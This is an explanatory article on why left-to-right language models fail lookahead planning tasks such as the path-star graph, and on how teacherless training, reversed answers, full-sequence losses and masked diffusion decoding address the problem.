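# Why left-to-right language models struggle with global planning, and whether other ways of generating text avoid the problem

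## How these models generate text, and what planning demands of them

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text and can therefore write it. Nearly all commercial models are autoregressive, meaning that they write from left to right, one small piece at a time, with each piece depending on those before it. This works well for ordinary prose but is a less obvious fit for tasks in which the beginning of the answer depends on the end, such as planning a route, drawing up a timetable or solving a Sudoku. Since 2024, researchers have built small tasks of this kind on which left-to-right models fail, but they disagree about the cause. Some blame the order of writing and have built models that fill in an answer in any order or repeatedly refine a whole answer. Others think the training is at fault, and have made left-to-right models succeed by training them differently.

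Suppose a host has to seat Ann, Ben, Cal and Dee in a row of four chairs. Cal needs chair 4, Ben must sit next to Cal, and Ann must not sit next to Ben. The only arrangement that works is Ann, Dee, Ben, Cal. This is a globally constrained problem because the rules link the chairs, so a name that looks fine in its own chair can make the whole arrangement fail. *Beyond Autoregression* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "subgoal" for a single token of the answer, treated as a separate thing for the model to learn to predict. In this example, each chair is a subgoal.

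Some of the four subgoals are harder than others. A rule directly determines who sits in chair 4, but chair 1 takes a chain of deductions: Cal in chair 4 puts Ben in chair 3, which keeps Ann out of chair 2 and leaves her only chair 1. A host who writes the names from left to right has to finish that reasoning before writing the first name. Working out a later part of the answer before committing to an earlier part is lookahead, and Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, call tasks that require it lookahead tasks.

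### Left to right, one token at a time

Models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A forward pass is one run of the network, from the tokens it receives to the probabilities it puts out. A left-to-right model needs one forward pass for every token it writes. Each pass goes through the same number of layers, so the computation behind a token is the same for an easy question as for a hard one. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a prominent critic of left-to-right models, said in a 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, that the computation that goes into an answer is the size of the network times the number of tokens. A model therefore gets more computation by writing more tokens, which is one reason a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before its final answer, can help.

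The mathematics of left-to-right writing is the chain rule of probability. The probability of a whole text x is a product with one factor per token:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

The vertical bar means "given", so the factor for token n is p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), the probability of that token given everything to its left. Suppose a model has read the seating rules and gives the four correct names probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. The correct row then has a probability of 0.36. Training adjusts the network to raise this number across many examples, or equivalently to lower the next-token loss:

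L = −Σₙ log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

For the seating row, the loss is −log 0.36, or about 1.02 with natural logarithms. Most of this loss comes from chair 1, where the model assigned a probability of 0.5.

The factors have the same form in training and in use, but the earlier tokens x₁, …, xₙ₋₁ come from different sources. In training, the network always receives the correct earlier tokens, whatever it would have written itself, a method called teacher forcing. When the model learns to predict chair 3, it is given "Ann, Dee" even if its own first choice would have been Dee. At inference, when the model writes for a user, there is no correct text to supply, so the network receives its own earlier output. Bachmann and Nagarajan insist on distinguishing the two phases because people call both "next-token prediction" and they can fail in different ways.

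Teacher forcing is popular because it is computationally efficient. In a transformer, the standard network, each position in a text can draw on information from other positions. Left-to-right models add a causal mask, which blocks information from later positions. A single forward pass over a finished text can then predict the next token at every position, and no prediction can draw on the token it is meant to predict. Generation can't be done in a single pass because the model must write each token before using it as input for the next.

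### Masked diffusion: hide, predict, reveal, repeat

The best-developed alternative drops the fixed order. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, give a clear account of it, and they trained a model of 8 billion parameters this way that performed about as well as Meta's LLaMA3 model of the same size. Training repeats three steps:

1. Take a text from the data and draw a random number t between 0 and 1.
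2. Hide each token with probability t, by replacing it with a blank marker.
3. Have the network predict all the hidden tokens at once, and score it on those tokens only.

There is no causal mask, so the network can use visible tokens on both sides of a gap. The loss is

L = −E[ (1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | the partly hidden text) ]

where the sum runs over the hidden positions and E is the average over texts, values of t and random choices of what to hide. With t at 0.5, the seating row might become "? Dee ? Cal", and the network would have to restore Ann and Ben. The factor 1/t makes up for the small number of hidden tokens when t is low. *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2024) describes a loss of this family as a weighted average of ordinary fill-in-the-blank losses, and the weights matter. As *dQwen3.5* (2026) points out, the standard weighting counts a hidden token for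 more in a nearly complete text than in a nearly empty one. Yet the nearly empty texts are the ones in which the model makes its first commitments. *dQwen3.5* therefore weights all hidden tokens equally.

To generate text, the model starts from an answer that is all blanks. It predicts every blank, keeps some predictions, turns the rest back into blanks, and runs again on the result. The basic version chooses which predictions to keep at random, while confidence-based decoding keeps the ones the model gives the highest probability. The table compares an ideal run of confidence-based decoding with left-to-right generation.

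| Forward pass | Left to right | Masked diffusion, surest chair first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (empty) | ? ? ? ? |
| 1 | Ann | ? ? ? Cal |
| 2 | Ann Dee | ? ? Ben Cal |
| 3 | Ann Dee Ben | Ann ? Ben Cal |
| 4 | Ann Dee Ben Cal | Ann Dee Ben Cal |

The right-hand column follows the order in which a person would solve the puzzle, and no single pass has to work out the whole chain of deductions. A trained model isn't guaranteed to find this order. If it happens to fill chair 1 first, its first step is just as hard as the left-to-right model's.

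A masked diffusion model can also finish sooner by revealing several tokens per pass, but those tokens may conflict. It predicts each blank separately within a pass, so if it gives Ann and Dee similar probabilities for both of the first two chairs, it may write Ann twice. The basic procedure also doesn't correct mistakes, because a token kept at one step is never changed later. Nie and colleagues use "remasking" to mean hiding the provisional predictions that the model does not keep. Remasking in the stricter sense, hiding a token that an earlier step had fixed, is an addition to the method.

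A model that can fill in tokens in any order is harder to train. *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (Kim, Shah and colleagues, 2025) points out that a left-to-right model learns one prediction problem per position, while a masked diffusion model has to learn a number that grows exponentially with length. If each choice of what to hide and which blank to predict counts as one problem, the four chairs give a left-to-right model 4 problems and a masked diffusion model 32, including those 4. *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* (Xue, Xie and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same relation in terms of order, with the masked diffusion loss equal to the next-token loss averaged over every possible order of the tokens. Four tokens have 24 possible orders, including left to right.

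### Two old arguments and their limits

The oldest defence of left-to-right models is the chain rule, which factorises every distribution over texts exactly into next-token probabilities. For any task, there is therefore a next-token predictor that performs it perfectly. In the seating problem, that predictor assigns a probability of 1 to Ann in chair 1. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept this but point out that it only establishes what a sufficiently powerful predictor can express, not whether training on the next-token loss will find that predictor. Whether a network of a given size can compute it in one forward pass is a separate question for complexity theory. The chain rule also holds for all 24 orders of the four names, so it is no reason to prefer one of them, although some orders are easier to learn than others.

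The oldest argument against left-to-right generation is that errors compound. If a model gets each token wrong with the same small probability e, independently of the others, the chance that all L tokens of an answer are right is (1 − e)^L. With an error rate of 0.01, a 200-token answer has about a 13% chance of being flawless. Versions of this argument go back to work on imitation learning in the 2000s, but LeCun made it famous. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) put the formula on a slide under the words "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" and called the problem unfixable without a major redesign. He showed it again at New York University in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, this time with a note that it assumes independent errors. He had already called that "a very strong assumption" in the Fridman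 interview.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three conditions that the formula needs: errors are equally likely at every position, they are independent, and the model never recovers from one. The first two fail in a test by Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary of words with number values, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total. The prompt supplied both the plan and the knowledge, so the models could fail only at execution. The best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, was near-perfect on the first step but made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The more wrong totals the researchers planted in the history, the lower the accuracy was at turn 100. Earlier mistakes made later ones more likely, so the models did worse than the formula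 predicts.

The same experiments contain the strongest evidence against LeCun's conclusion. Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer were unaffected by wrong totals, even when the whole history was wrong. When answering directly, DeepSeek-V3 could add up no more than six entries in a single turn. Its reasoning counterpart, R1, managed over 100, and GPT-5 managed 2,176 while getting at least 80% of the sums right. If errors were independent and permanent, GPT-5's result would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 steps. Either GPT-5 was that reliable or it corrected some of its errors along the way, and both possibilities count against the claim that long left-to-right outputs must go wrong.

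In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) also challenge the assumption of equal risk, but on different grounds. They argue that only a small share of tokens, about 9% in one study of natural text, depends on distant context, and that errors elsewhere become rare as context builds up. If 18 of the 200 tokens carried the 1% risk and the rest carried none, the chance of a flawless answer would be 83%. The paper synthesizes other people's findings, and nobody has yet measured these quantities together on one benchmark. Its argument is also least reassuring for puzzles like the seating row, where every token matters.

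*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), a recent formal treatment of compounding errors, simply assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. This is fair for a bare answer scored by exact match, where a single wrong token makes the answer wrong. It is not fair for a chain of thought, because a model can write down a wrong answer, revise it and end up right, as a commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* observed. An outside checker that rejects bad steps has a similar effect. LeCun has since narrowed his position. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that a "pure LLM" does no search, and that systems which generate many candidates and select the best are no longer pure LLMs. On that reading, the formula describes one way of using a left-to-right model. It would apply equally well to basic masked diffusion,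 which also never changes a token once it has been filled in.

Bachmann and Nagarajan have a more basic objection, which is the one that matters for planning. The formula assumes a predictor that is nearly always right, so it describes how a model can go wrong while carrying out a good plan. It doesn't cover a model that never learned to plan. A model that cannot do the lookahead in the seating problem might pick between Ann and Dee at random for chair 1, but fill every later chair correctly after a correct start. Half its answers would fail, all at the first token, with no accumulation of errors. A checker could fix this by asking again when there are only two candidates, but if there are thousands and the model has learned nothing about which is right, asking again is blind search. Bachmann and Nagarajan showed that teacher forcing can produce such a model, on a path-finding task so simple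 that the failure is surprising.

### Five places where a failure may lie

When a model fails a planning task, then, the fault may lie in any of five places:

- The architecture. The network cannot compute the answer in the passes it has, or its causal mask withholds something it needs.
- The training objective. The network could hold the right predictor, but the loss does not lead training to it.
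- The data. There are too few examples, or they present the answer in an awkward order.
- The decoding procedure. The predictions are good, but the rule that turns them into text fills positions in a bad order or cannot take a token back.
- Room for written reasoning. The model could solve the problem in a chain of thought but has to answer at once.

An experiment can separate these only by changing one and holding the others constant, but the usual comparison of a left-to-right model with a masked diffusion model changes at least three. Xue and colleagues avoided this by training both objectives on the same causal architecture. The any-order version learned markedly more slowly at first, which the shared architecture cannot explain. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) likewise set out to vary only the factorisation, keeping the data pipeline and the basic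 architecture the same.

Even a careful comparison can leave the cause of a difference unclear. In *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Vicentino (2026) trained one small model of each kind on the same children's stories for the same number of steps. The left-to-right model began 99.8% of its stories with "Once", while the diffusion model's openings varied widely. Vicentino attributes this to architecture, but the diffusion model also had a different loss and 32% more parameters. It generated text with a repetition penalty and a higher starting temperature, which makes sampling more random. Any of these might have made its openings more varied.

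## The path-star task: a simple route that next-token training fails to learn

The debate over left-to-right planning began with a puzzle much easier than the seating problem. Bachmann and Nagarajan reduced lookahead to finding a route through a "path-star" graph. A graph is a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges). In a path-star graph, d arms run outward from a central start node and never meet. Each arm has l nodes, counting the start. The last node of one arm is the goal, and the model must write out the nodes from the start to the goal.

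Take a graph with two arms of four nodes, 5-8-2-6 and 5-3-9-7, and let 7 be the goal. The model doesn't see a drawing. It reads a shuffled list of edges, followed by the start and the goal, and then has to write the route:

- Edges: 9→7, 5→8, 2→6, 5→3, 8→2, 3→9
- Start and goal: 5, 7
- Answer: 5, 3, 9, 7

Each edge lists the node nearer the start first. Every graph has new random labels and a new edge order, so remembering earlier graphs helps little. Bachmann and Nagarajan drew the labels from a pool of 100, so even their smallest graphs, with two arms of five nodes, can be labeled in hundreds of quadrillions of ways.

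The only decision comes right after 5, where the next node could be 8 or 3. You could follow both arms outward to see which ends at 7, but it is simpler to work backward from the goal, which involves no choices. The only edge into 7 comes from 9, and the only edge into 9 comes from 3, which is next to the start. Reversing these steps gives the answer, so the task needs only a very simple kind of lookahead.

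### How teacher forcing gives most of the answer away

Teacher forcing trains the model to predict each node of the route separately, given the correct earlier nodes. The question already includes the start node, so the model predicts only the other three.

| Node to predict | Correct nodes supplied | Easiest way to get it right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | Trace the route back from the goal, because two edges leave 5 |
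| 9 | 5, 3 | Find the one edge that leaves 3 |
| 7 | 5, 3, 9 | Find the one edge that leaves 9 |

To predict 9 and 7, the model can ignore the goal and look up a single edge for each. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a show horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to involuntary cues from its coach. The horse got the answers wrong when the coach was absent. In the path-star task, the cue is the part of the answer that teacher forcing reveals.

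The lookup is easy for a network to learn because it takes little more than an induction head, a common attention mechanism that finds an earlier copy of the current token and returns whatever followed it. Networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones, and *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this deprives the complicated ones of training signal. A model that has learned the lookup and guesses between 3 and 8 has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, on the example. All of that loss comes from the first node after the start. The other two nodes contribute nothing, so they no longer train the network to trace the route back from the goal.

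Most previously known shortcuts in language models link the question to the answer. For example, a model may predict the first digits of a product from the first digits of the numbers being multiplied. Such shortcuts tend to fail on unfamiliar kinds of problem, such as multiplying longer numbers. The Clever Hans cheat links one part of the answer to another, so it works only while something supplies the correct earlier part. It can therefore fail even on new graphs of exactly the kind the model trained on. This failure doesn't come from a shortage of data, because the lookup gives the right result on every training graph, however many there are.

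### Why the first node is hard to learn alone

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the first node after the start the "indecipherable token". To find this node from the goal, the model has to look up the goal's predecessor, then that node's predecessor, and so on, with feedback only on the final result. One wrong lookup leads to an arbitrary node in the graph, and later lookups can't correct the error. A network that gets nearly every step right therefore scores no better than one that gets every step wrong, so the small improvements that training relies on don't lower the loss.

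Their Proposition 3 generalizes this. Suppose a task takes l steps in sequence, and the learner has to choose each step from a set C of candidate operations. One candidate might be "find this label in the edge list and return the token just before it", while others return tokens from further away. Suppose also that changing any one step completely changes the first tokens of the answer. Learning the task from those first tokens alone then takes Ω(|C|^l) time, which grows at least in proportion to the number of candidates raised to the power l.

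With 10 candidate operations for each of 5 steps, there are 10⁵ = 100,000 possible sequences, and only one is right. If training gave feedback after every step, the learner could work out each step separately and would need at most 50 trials. With 10 steps, it would need at most 100 trials, even though there would be 10 billion possible sequences.

The path-star task doesn't clearly meet all of the proposition's conditions. The learner must start without help, such as earlier training on worked solutions. The arms must be long enough that the first node isn't the one before the goal, and the edge list must be too long for the model to memorise what to do for every possible order. The learner must also have no tendency to repeat the same operation. Every step in a path-star graph is the same, "find the predecessor", so a learner with that tendency would have only 10 possibilities to try in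 the example above. Bachmann and Nagarajan list this exception and note that repeated steps allow parallel methods, which don't have to work through the route one node at a time.

They describe their case as empirical and conceptual and offer no formal proof. The proposition assumes a learner that gets feedback only from the first tokens, so even if it holds, it doesn't show that teacher forcing must lead to this situation. It also doesn't address what a network can compute. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, proved that a left-to-right transformer with suitable weights can solve the task, so the difficulty lies in finding those weights by training.

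*The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) gives a more formal argument for that difficulty. It proves that once a model has perfected the cheat, learning the right route is at least as hard as learning parity, the task of telling whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or an even number of ones. Changing any digit flips the answer, so a partly correct method is useless. Parity is known to be hard for the gradient-based methods that train neural networks, and theorists conjecture that the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the length of the string.

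Noroozizadeh and colleagues found a setting in which models can learn the same decision. The original task supplies a new graph with every question, but here the models memorised one large path-star graph during training. They then had to name the first node on the route to a given end node. Although they received no feedback on the rest of the route, some reached 100% accuracy on unseen routes in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. While memorising the edges, the models had learned to represent nodes on the same arm as similar to each other, which replaced a chain of lookups with something closer to a single comparison. Proposition 3 therefore applies only when the model has no such alternative to composing the steps, which seems to be the case when it has only just read the graph.

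### The failure in practice

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested their account on three networks. GPT-Mini is a 12-layer transformer that they trained from scratch. GPT-2 Large is a 36-layer transformer that OpenAI had already trained on ordinary text. Mamba is a recurrent network, which reads a sequence by updating a running summary and has no attention mechanism. For each choice of d and l, they trained the networks on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape, so longer or more numerous arms could not explain a low score. They scored the routes by exact match.

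On new graphs, all three networks did about as well as picking one of the d arms at random, which gives a score of 1/d. They scored just under 50% with two arms, 19% to 20% with five, and 8% to 10% with ten. Lengthening the arms of the two-arm graphs from 5 nodes to 20 made almost no difference. Yet the networks had fitted their training graphs perfectly, which means they had memorised the first node for each one. Some networks begin to generalise long after they have memorised their training data, an effect known as grokking. To rule this out, Bachmann and Nagarajan ran the models that took less compute to train for up to 500 epochs, or passes through the data, and the scores stayed near chance.

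The networks failed even on the smallest graphs. These have 8 edges, which can appear in 40,320 orders, so 200,000 examples would cover nearly all of them. A network could in principle have memorised where to find the first node for each order, whatever the labels. This case is one of the exceptions to Proposition 3.

A score of 1/d fits the predicted mechanism but doesn't prove it, so Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random neighbour of the start as the first node and let the model continue. In the example, the model might receive "5, 8" while the goal is still 7. A model that had computed the route from the goal might return to 9 and 7, whereas one that relies on the lookup will write 2 and 6 and finish at the wrong end. On graphs with up to ten arms, the models followed the supplied arm to its end 96% to 100% of the time. With two arms, about half of the supplied nodes were wrong, yet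 GPT-Mini followed the supplied arm 99.7% of the time.

Given the correct first node, GPT-Mini completed routes of up to 40 nodes with very few mistakes. Almost all the failure therefore happens at the first decision rather than through compounding errors, and a lower error rate on the later nodes would not help.

The first node is hard to learn even without the lookup. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 Large to predict only that node, it scored 50.2% on graphs with two arms of five nodes and 18.9% on graphs with five such arms, again about chance. Learning the lookup therefore hurts indirectly, by removing the feedback that the rest of the route could have provided.

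Other researchers have reproduced the failure. Frydenlund used 2 million training graphs, ten times as many, and reshuffled the edges on every pass. None of the 11 runs succeeded at any of the four sizes tested, from two arms to five, and training on the first node alone failed just as consistently. Hu and colleagues also found scores no better than 1/d, as did Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues in *The Factorization Curse* (2024).

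### Two changes that make the task learnable

The first change was to reverse the answer, so the model learns to write 7, 9, 3, 5. The model copies the goal first, then finds each later node with a single lookup from the one before it. It never has to choose between arms, because there is no junction on the way back. This is still next-token prediction with teacher forcing, and it works almost perfectly. In Frydenlund's replication, all 11 runs with reversed answers succeeded at every size.

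The second change, teacherless training, keeps the original order but hides the answer from the model's input. Other researchers had proposed the technique to make generation faster. Where teacher forcing would supply "5, 3, 9", the model receives a row of identical dummy tokens, and it has to predict the whole route from the graph, the start and the goal. The loss is the next-token loss with dummy tokens in place of the earlier answer tokens, where rᵢ is token i of the answer:

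L = −Σᵢ log p(rᵢ | graph, start, goal, dummy tokens)

When the trained model answers a question, it again receives dummy tokens in place of its own earlier output, so it has no previous node to use for the lookup. The table shows the percentage of new graphs that GPT-2 Large solved after each kind of training in Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments.

| Graph | Random choice of arm | Standard training | Teacherless | Reversed answer |
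|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 5 nodes | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 arms of 20 nodes | 50 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 arms of 5 nodes | 20 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 arms of 5 nodes | 10 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 arms of 5 nodes | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

A model that scores near 1/d has learned the lookup and can write a valid route to some end node, which is sometimes the right one. A zero in the teacherless column is a different failure, in which the model usually could not fit even its training graphs, probably because there was no easy rule to start from. Among the other networks trained this way, GPT-Mini solved only the smallest graphs and Mamba solved none. Hu and colleagues similarly found that teacherless training succeeded on two arms of five nodes but not on more or longer arms.

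The order in which the model learned the nodes helps explain why teacherless training worked in some cases. On graphs with five arms, GPT-2 Large became accurate on the later nodes first and on the first node last. In the running example, 9 is one lookup back from the goal and 3 is one lookup back from 9, so a model that has learned to find 9 needs only one more step to find 3. The later nodes therefore provide step-by-step feedback, and the search in Proposition 3 is so long because it lacks this feedback. The model must have worked out the rest of the route internally by the time it produces the first node, so a left-to-right network can learn this kind of lookahead.

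### What the two changes say about the cause

Both results point to the training objective, rather than the Transformer, as the cause of the failure. Success on reversed answers shows that the same networks can follow edges backwards and can learn to do so through ordinary training. When predicting the first node, a teacherless model has the same useful information, architecture and causal mask as a standard one. Yet on graphs with ten arms, GPT-2 Large found the route 97.8% of the time after teacherless training and 10.3% after standard training. Differences in how the tokens are generated cannot explain this gap, since there are no earlier mistakes to affect the first node. Mamba also fails under standard training, which is further evidence that attention is not the cause.

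The order of the data matters as well. Reversing the route changes only the order of the answer, not the training objective, so next-token prediction fails here because the answer begins with its hardest part, the choice of branch. The reversed route is also the reasoning a model would need to write down before answering. A chain of thought could include it, but in the standard format the nodes that would help the model choose a branch come after the choice.

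These experiments also don't fully rule out left-to-right architectures as a cause of the failure, because all three networks read the edge list in one direction and cannot use later edges when they reach 3→9. Frydenlund changed the input so that the edges of each arm stayed together and in order, and put the start and goal before the graph. Every run then succeeded with ordinary next-token training. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the new format lets the model find the first node by counting back a fixed number of positions from the goal, as *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) later pointed out.

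Left-to-right models have since learned the original task too. For example, Trainin, Abend and colleagues achieved this in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) by using up to 50 million fresh graphs and a loss that also covered the graph description. The 2024 results are so far evidence about one training set-up and do not establish a fixed limit on what left-to-right models can learn. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports that masked diffusion models come close to 100% accuracy on the task but train unstably.

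### From routes to stories

Bachmann and Nagarajan saw a milder version of the effect in three-digit addition, where carrying makes the first digits of a sum depend on later ones. GPT-Mini needed fewer examples with teacherless training than with standard training, and slightly fewer still when it wrote the sum backwards. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect a form of the cheat here too, since the first digits of a sum can hint at the next ones, but they could not identify it as clearly as they had on the graphs.

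Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that the same problem arises in fiction. In their example, Alex and Bob are trying to defeat an evil king when Bob suddenly attacks Alex and loses. With his last words, Bob reveals that he was a double agent who lost on purpose, and he passes on the secret Alex needs to win. The writer has to decide on this resolution before writing the betrayal. But a model in training has already received the betrayal and most of the confession when it predicts the resolution, so it can fit that part by simple deduction. They suspect the model would then learn to treat the earlier events as arbitrary, and that its own stories would contain random twists followed by contrived explanations.

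They did not test this idea. They say that testing it is not straightforward and that it is unclear whether the failure affects ordinary text at all. The analogy is also loose. The path-star argument depends on partial understanding not helping a model predict the first node, but the opening of a story usually contains many small clues to what follows, and a model can lower its loss a little by picking up any of them. Frydenlund's 2025 paper calls the conjecture unfounded, or at least extremely limited, because standard methods can learn the path-star task after minor changes to it.

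*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) came somewhat closer to creative work, using small abstract tasks that stand in for activities such as drawing analogies and inventing mathematics problems. Models with teacherless or diffusion training produced more diverse and original output than models with next-token training. These tasks are still far simpler than plotting a story, and nobody in this line of work has yet shown that next-token training is why a model's stories are contrived.

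## The path-star task solved: more data, a fuller loss, or backward decoding

In the original path-star experiments, every left-to-right model with standard training guessed the first branch. Trainin and colleagues have since trained left-to-right models that nearly always choose it correctly, and diffusion models that learn to do so from far fewer graphs. They built both kinds on the same 12-layer transformer with 21.5 million parameters, changing only the mask, the training objective and the generation method. Each run used up to 50 million graphs without repeats, so memorising them could not help.

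### Scoring the graph as well as the path

Each training example in these experiments is one sequence containing the edge list, the start and goal, and the path. For the earlier graph with arms 5-8-2-6 and 5-3-9-7, the sequence has 12 tokens for the edges, 2 for the question and 4 for the path. Training usually computes the next-token loss on only the 4 path tokens. The full-sequence loss covers all 18 tokens, so the model must also learn to predict the edge list. At test time, models trained either way receive the graph and write only the path.

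With the path-only loss, the left-to-right models failed to converge even after 50 million graphs. With the full-sequence loss, they got more than 95% of new paths exactly right in most settings. Trainin and colleagues name one setting where they failed, a graph with two arms of ten nodes each. That graph has 19 nodes, fewer than half as many as the graph with ten arms of five nodes, which the models did learn, so arm length seems to be a bigger obstacle than graph size.

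Predicting the edge list helps even though its labels are random. Frydenlund left the list out of the loss in 2024 because of that randomness, but it is partly predictable. Suppose the model has read 9→7, 5→8, 2→6, 5→3 and 8→2. One arm is complete and the other has a gap, so the last edge must be 3→9. To predict that edge, the model has to join edges into arms, which it also has to do to choose the first branch. Trainin and colleagues likewise suggest that the fuller loss makes the model represent the graph's structure, but they have not worked out how this happens.

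The left-to-right models' accuracy first rose to 1/d, the accuracy of choosing an arm at random, and stayed there for a long time before rising to nearly 100%. Learning the one-edge lookup therefore delays the full solution but doesn't prevent it. Larger models reached the second rise sooner but still plateaued before it.

### Why a solvable task is hard to learn

Frydenlund's proof that a transformer can solve the task used RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to what transformer layers can do. The simplest programs follow the arms one edge at a time, so they need more layers as the arms get longer. A more complicated program doubles the distance covered at each step, so the number of layers it needs grows only with the logarithm of the arm length.

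A left-to-right model needs extra rules because its causal mask only lets it look back at earlier tokens. In the example, 3→9 comes last, so the network can look back from it to 5→3 and 9→7 and join the arm. In another shuffle, 3→9 might come first, and the network would have to look back to it from the later edges instead. In a 2025 paper, Frydenlund removed this complication by keeping each arm's edges in order while interleaving them with those of other arms. The interleaving also ruled out the counting shortcut of the 2024 format. Left-to-right models could then learn the task with ordinary training, so the causal mask accounts for part of the difficulty.

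Overfitting explains another part of the failure. With 100 labels, there are so many possible graphs that a training set almost never contains the same graph with two different goals. A model can then fit the answers through accidental combinations of labels, without learning that the goal determines the correct arm. Frydenlund added copies of each training graph with a different goal. This reduced overfitting, and several models without a causal mask on the graph solved the task more often, but left-to-right models still failed when the edges were fully shuffled.

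In the 2025 paper, training on 100 million freshly generated graphs avoided overfitting, but the left-to-right baseline still could not solve graphs with two arms of five nodes. Frydenlund concludes that training lacks easier versions of the same problem. Predicting the later nodes of the path could have provided them, but teacher forcing gives the model the preceding node, so it only has to look up one edge. Frydenlund calls this "supervision adulteration", meaning that additional information in training deprives the model of practice it would otherwise get.

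One remedy is to name a random node on the arm as the goal during training. In the example, the goal might be 3, 9 or 7, so finding the first branch takes zero, one or two lookups, and the model can build up from the easy cases. Training still uses teacher forcing and the model can still learn the shortcut, but it can now learn the task on small graphs. Hiding or replacing some of the earlier path nodes also helps, as does mixing arms of different lengths. None of these changes worked well on larger graphs. The random-goal method was also sensitive to the setup, succeeding in only 3 of 20 runs when Frydenlund went back to a fixed dataset, 100 labels and a question placed after the graph. That may be why the same idea failed for Hu and colleagues.

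One failed remedy casts doubt on whether the path-star task tests planning. Frydenlund had models write out the first and last node of every arm before giving the path, with the pairs sorted by label. The models learned to identify and sort the first and last nodes but not to match them, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. Matching them requires following edges from one end of an arm to the other, but not choosing between arms. Frydenlund therefore argues that the hard part is reconstructing an arm from shuffled edges, not planning. The distinction is partly verbal, since looking ahead in this task consists of reconstructing the arm. But it limits what we can infer from the failure about other planning problems, where the links between steps may be much easier to see.

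### Why the reports disagree

In October 2025, Noroozizadeh and colleagues wrote that the next-token objective fails on this task even with enough data. That fits the path-only results, but not those with the full-sequence loss. The length of the arms also matters. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained small left-to-right models to predict only the first branch. Their eight-layer model solved graphs with two to five arms of four nodes, counting the start. With arms of five nodes, it did no better than chance, and extra layers, wider layers or more attention heads did not help. Bachmann and Nagarajan's smallest graphs had arms of five nodes, just beyond this limit.

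| Experiment | Training graphs | Tokens in the loss | Left-to-right result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachmann and Nagarajan | 200,000, reused | Path | Chance from two arms of 5 nodes upward |
| Frydenlund, 2024 | 2 million, reshuffled | Path | Chance on two to five arms of 5 nodes |
| Frydenlund, 2025 | 100 million, fresh | Path | Failure even on two arms of 5 nodes |
| Trainin and colleagues | Up to 50 million, fresh | Path | No convergence |
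| Trainin and colleagues | Up to 50 million, fresh | Graph and path | Above 95% in most settings, but not on two arms of 10 nodes |
| Xu and colleagues | 100,000, reused | First branch | Solved with two to five arms of 4 nodes, chance with arms of 5 |

More data was not enough when the loss covered only the path, since models still failed with 100 million graphs. The clearest evidence for the fuller loss comes from Trainin and colleagues, who compared two versions with the same architecture and the same number of training graphs. The path-only models might have converged with more graphs, though.

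Large pretrained models get somewhat further. Xu and colleagues lightly fine-tuned GPT-4o (on 100 examples) and Qwen3-32B (on 2,000) to name the first branch without any written reasoning, and both succeeded on arms of six nodes but not seven. The March 2026 version of GPT-5.4 reached eight nodes from examples in the prompt. Models could also apply the method to longer arms than they could learn it from. Those trained on six-node arms beat chance on arms of up to nine nodes, although training directly on the longer arms had taught them nothing.

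When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the backward trace before answering, the models learned to handle twenty steps within 20 training updates. Writing out the trace made the problem easy because each step requires looking up only one edge, and training gives feedback on every step.

### Diffusion fills in the path backwards

A diffusion model can take the same easy route, from the goal backward, without writing anything extra. In the running example, if it fills one blank per pass, it can copy the goal, 7, into the last position and then find 9 and 3 with one lookup each. It can copy the start, 5, from the question at any time. When it fills the position after the start, the next node, 9, is already filled in, so it doesn't have to choose a branch.

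Trainin and colleagues recorded which position the model filled at each step and found that it consistently worked from the goal towards the start, although they had not built this order into it. During training, it also learned the positions in that order, starting near the goal. Random hiding helps because some training examples leave 7 visible and hide 9, which gives the model practice at a single backward step.

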